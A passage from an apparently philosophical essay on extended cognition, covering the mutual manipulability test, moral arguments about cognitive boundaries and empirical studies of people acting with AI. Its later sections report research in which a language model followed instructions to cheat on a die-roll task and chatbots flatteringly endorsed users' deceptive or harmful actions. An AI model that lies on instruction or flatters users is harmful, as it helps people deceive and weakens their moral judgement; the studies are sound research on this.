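The second condition is called mutual manipulability. The hippocampus meets it for navigation, because a rat with a damaged hippocampus gets lost in a maze, and putting a healthy rat in a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus. A power station does not meet it for the man's ability to notice signs of distress. If the electricity failed and he could not charge his glasses, he would miss some of these signs, but nothing measurable happens at the power station when he notices one.

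The emotion-reading helmet that Telakivi and colleagues imagine for Riku is a good test case. A researcher could change the helmet's activity by making it report "calm" when a friend is upset, and Riku would probably not notice that she was upset. To test the other direction, the researcher could ask Riku to find out how his friend is feeling and check whether the helmet's activity changes, which depends on its design.

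| Possible component | Does changing it change Riku's noticing? | Does changing Riku's noticing change it? |
|---|---|---|
| A helmet that classifies every face in the room all day | Yes | No |
| A helmet that analyses a face when Riku attends to it | Yes | Yes |
| A helmet that also learns from his corrections | Yes | Yes |
| His friend's face | Yes | Often, because she relaxes when he responds |

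The test gives a useful result for the first helmet, which is more like a noticeboard that Riku consults. It also gives defenders of extended cognition something to look for in the other two. But the friend's face passes as well, and hardly anyone thinks her face is part of Riku's capacity. Craver's first condition would exclude it, since her face is not part of Riku. Applied strictly, that condition also excludes the helmet. We could apply it instead to a larger system that includes the helmet, but then we have already decided where the boundary is.

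Krickel (2020), in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, calls a similar difficulty the "Challenge of Trivial Extendedness". The mechanisms behind much of our behaviour include things outside the body, but this should not count as extended cognition. Krickel therefore adds that a cognitive component must be "behavior unspecific", meaning roughly that it is not tied to one kind of behaviour. This would probably exclude the friend's face, which matters only to dealings with her. The helmet is harder to classify. It only reads emotions, but Riku can use its readings to comfort a friend, change the subject or win at poker.

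Timing is another difficulty. On a common view, causes come before their effects, while the parts of a process occur during it. If Riku's noticing begins when the warning reaches him, the helmet's analysis came earlier and is a cause. If it begins when he turns towards his friend, the analysis happens during it and could be a part. The same question arises for his own visual system, which also processes what he sees before he becomes aware of anything. The experiment measures when each event happens, but those measurements cannot establish when the noticing starts.

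Critics have also attacked the test itself. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini argued in 2017 that nobody can manipulate a whole and its part independently, as the test requires, because the part belongs to the whole. In *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited* (2021), Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied with a revised theory based on matching experiments at the two levels. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Baumgartner and Casini deny that the revision both keeps the spirit of the original and avoids its confusions.

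*From mutual manipulation to cognitive extension* defends a version in which some causes can also be parts. When the elements of a system continuously affect one another, there may be no clear distinction between causing a process and being part of it. The helmet that learns from Riku's corrections comes closest to this case. But Riku and his friend also affect each other continuously when they talk, so the version needs a further restriction to exclude her.

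### Whether moral considerations can decide

If science does not settle where the boundary lies, moral considerations might. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza have argued that we should prefer the extended view of cognition to the embedded view because the extended view is more progressive and inclusive. In *Moral Reasons Not to Posit Extended Cognitive Systems*, Cassinadri (2022) criticises four of their arguments, which concern legitimate interventions, extended agency, better protection and better treatment.

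Cassinadri concludes that extended cognition has no moral implications by itself, because they always depend on further assumptions. The argument about protection is that if Riku's helmet is part of his mind, smashing it seems to be an attack on him as well as damage to his property, so a court might punish it more severely. Cassinadri answers that we can evaluate such cases on moral grounds whether the device is part of the person's mind or only affects it. A legislature could impose heavy penalties for destroying assistive devices because their owners depend on them, without taking a view about cognition.

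The belief that disabled people's devices are parts of their minds is not shown to be true by the good it might do them if everyone held it. Moral considerations are more relevant to deciding who should answer for an action. Telakivi and colleagues in effect allow this when they distinguish the parts of a cognitive process from the parts of an agent.

In *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, Heinrichs (2017) examines the opposite inference, from extended cognition to equal moral treatment. The philosopher Neil Levy had proposed a strong and a weak principle. Under the strong principle, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external things we think with is, other things being equal, morally equivalent to altering the brain. Under the weak principle, the two are equivalent only to the extent that our reasons for worrying about changes to the brain also apply to changes outside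 it.

Heinrichs accepts the weak principle but argues that the strong one needs a hidden premise that everything contributing to a mind has the same moral value. The premise is false in some cases that defenders of situated cognition often discuss. A baseball player catches a high ball by running so that the ball seems to move in a straight line, and its path is essential to how he solves the problem. But interfering with the ball only breaks the rules of a game, while interfering with his visual cortex would probably be a criminal assault.

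Heinrichs adds that the value of any external device is derivative. Otto's notebook matters because it belongs to a system that includes Otto, whose own value does not come from belonging to that system. How much a device matters depends largely on whether anything could replace it. If surgeons could never replace a hearing implant, destroying it would harm its owner as much as destroying a natural inner ear. Heinrichs uses the same criterion to distinguish mere tools, which the brain could do without, from external supports, which only another device could replace, and from extensions of the mind, which nothing could replace.

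How hard a device is to replace is a sensible guide to how badly losing it would harm someone, but a less convincing guide to what belongs to a mind. If the man with the glasses bought a spare pair, the first pair would become easier to replace, but he would still notice distress in the same way.

### How people behave when they act with AI

In 2025 Nils Köbis and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on people who delegated to AI a task that rewarded lying. Participants reported the results of die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. Some reported the numbers themselves. Others had a machine do it, and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing the data it would learn from, or setting a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

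About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they used explicit rules and only 12 to 16 per cent, depending on the study, when they used the dial. The reasons against lying were the same throughout, but people were much more willing to cheat when they did not have to state the lie explicitly. By Semler's standard of regulative control, the person and machine together responded to those reasons much less well than the person did alone.

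In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person or for a language model. When told to cheat outright in the die-roll task, roughly 40 per cent of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied in more than 90 per cent of cases. Explicitly forbidding the model to cheat in this task worked better than general appeals to ethics, but usually did not eliminate the cheating. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a human assistant who refuses to lie gives the person a second chance to respond to the reasons against lying, and an obedient machine removes that chance.

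People and AI working together can also do worse than one of them alone, even when nobody is tempted to cheat. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

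The result depended on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Working together brought a gain of 0.46 over the people when the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

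Most of these tasks had nothing to do with morality, and the AI systems are now old. But the pattern suggests that the man with the glasses may do worse than the software alone if he overrules it on a hunch, because he reads faces badly and will also struggle to tell when the software has misread one. He is better placed to judge whether a witness's distress outweighs the need for her testimony, so the combination might work best if he usually trusted the warning and made the decision himself.

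Advice can influence a person's decision more than they realise, even though the decision is supposed to remain theirs. Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Each participant first read a statement by ChatGPT, which had argued for the sacrifice on some occasions and against it on others. Their judgements tended to follow the advice they read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Yet 80 per cent said they would have given the same answer without it.

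Advice may also do more to encourage dishonesty than honesty. Margarita Leib and colleagues (2024) gave people advice before a die-rolling task in which they could earn more by lying. Advice that encouraged lying made people less honest, but advice that encouraged honesty did not make them more honest. It made no difference whether a person or an AI had written the advice, or whether the participants knew which. People may therefore use advice partly as an excuse for what they already wanted to do.

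Chatbots often provide such excuses. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

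Otto's notebook was a candidate for part of his mind partly because he trusted it. In Cheng's experiments, the answers that people trusted most also made them less responsive to the other person's side of the quarrel. A device could therefore become more closely integrated with someone's thinking while making that person a worse moral agent.

For the same reason, how well a person performs with a device cannot settle whether the device is part of him. A device that makes its user's decisions worse may still be part of him, as may the assistant that in effect makes Reko's choices. A printed checklist does not become part of a surgeon's mind because she makes fewer mistakes with it. The record of lies in Köbis's study would have been the same whether each participant and machine were one extended agent, a person with a tool, or two agents, one obeying the other.
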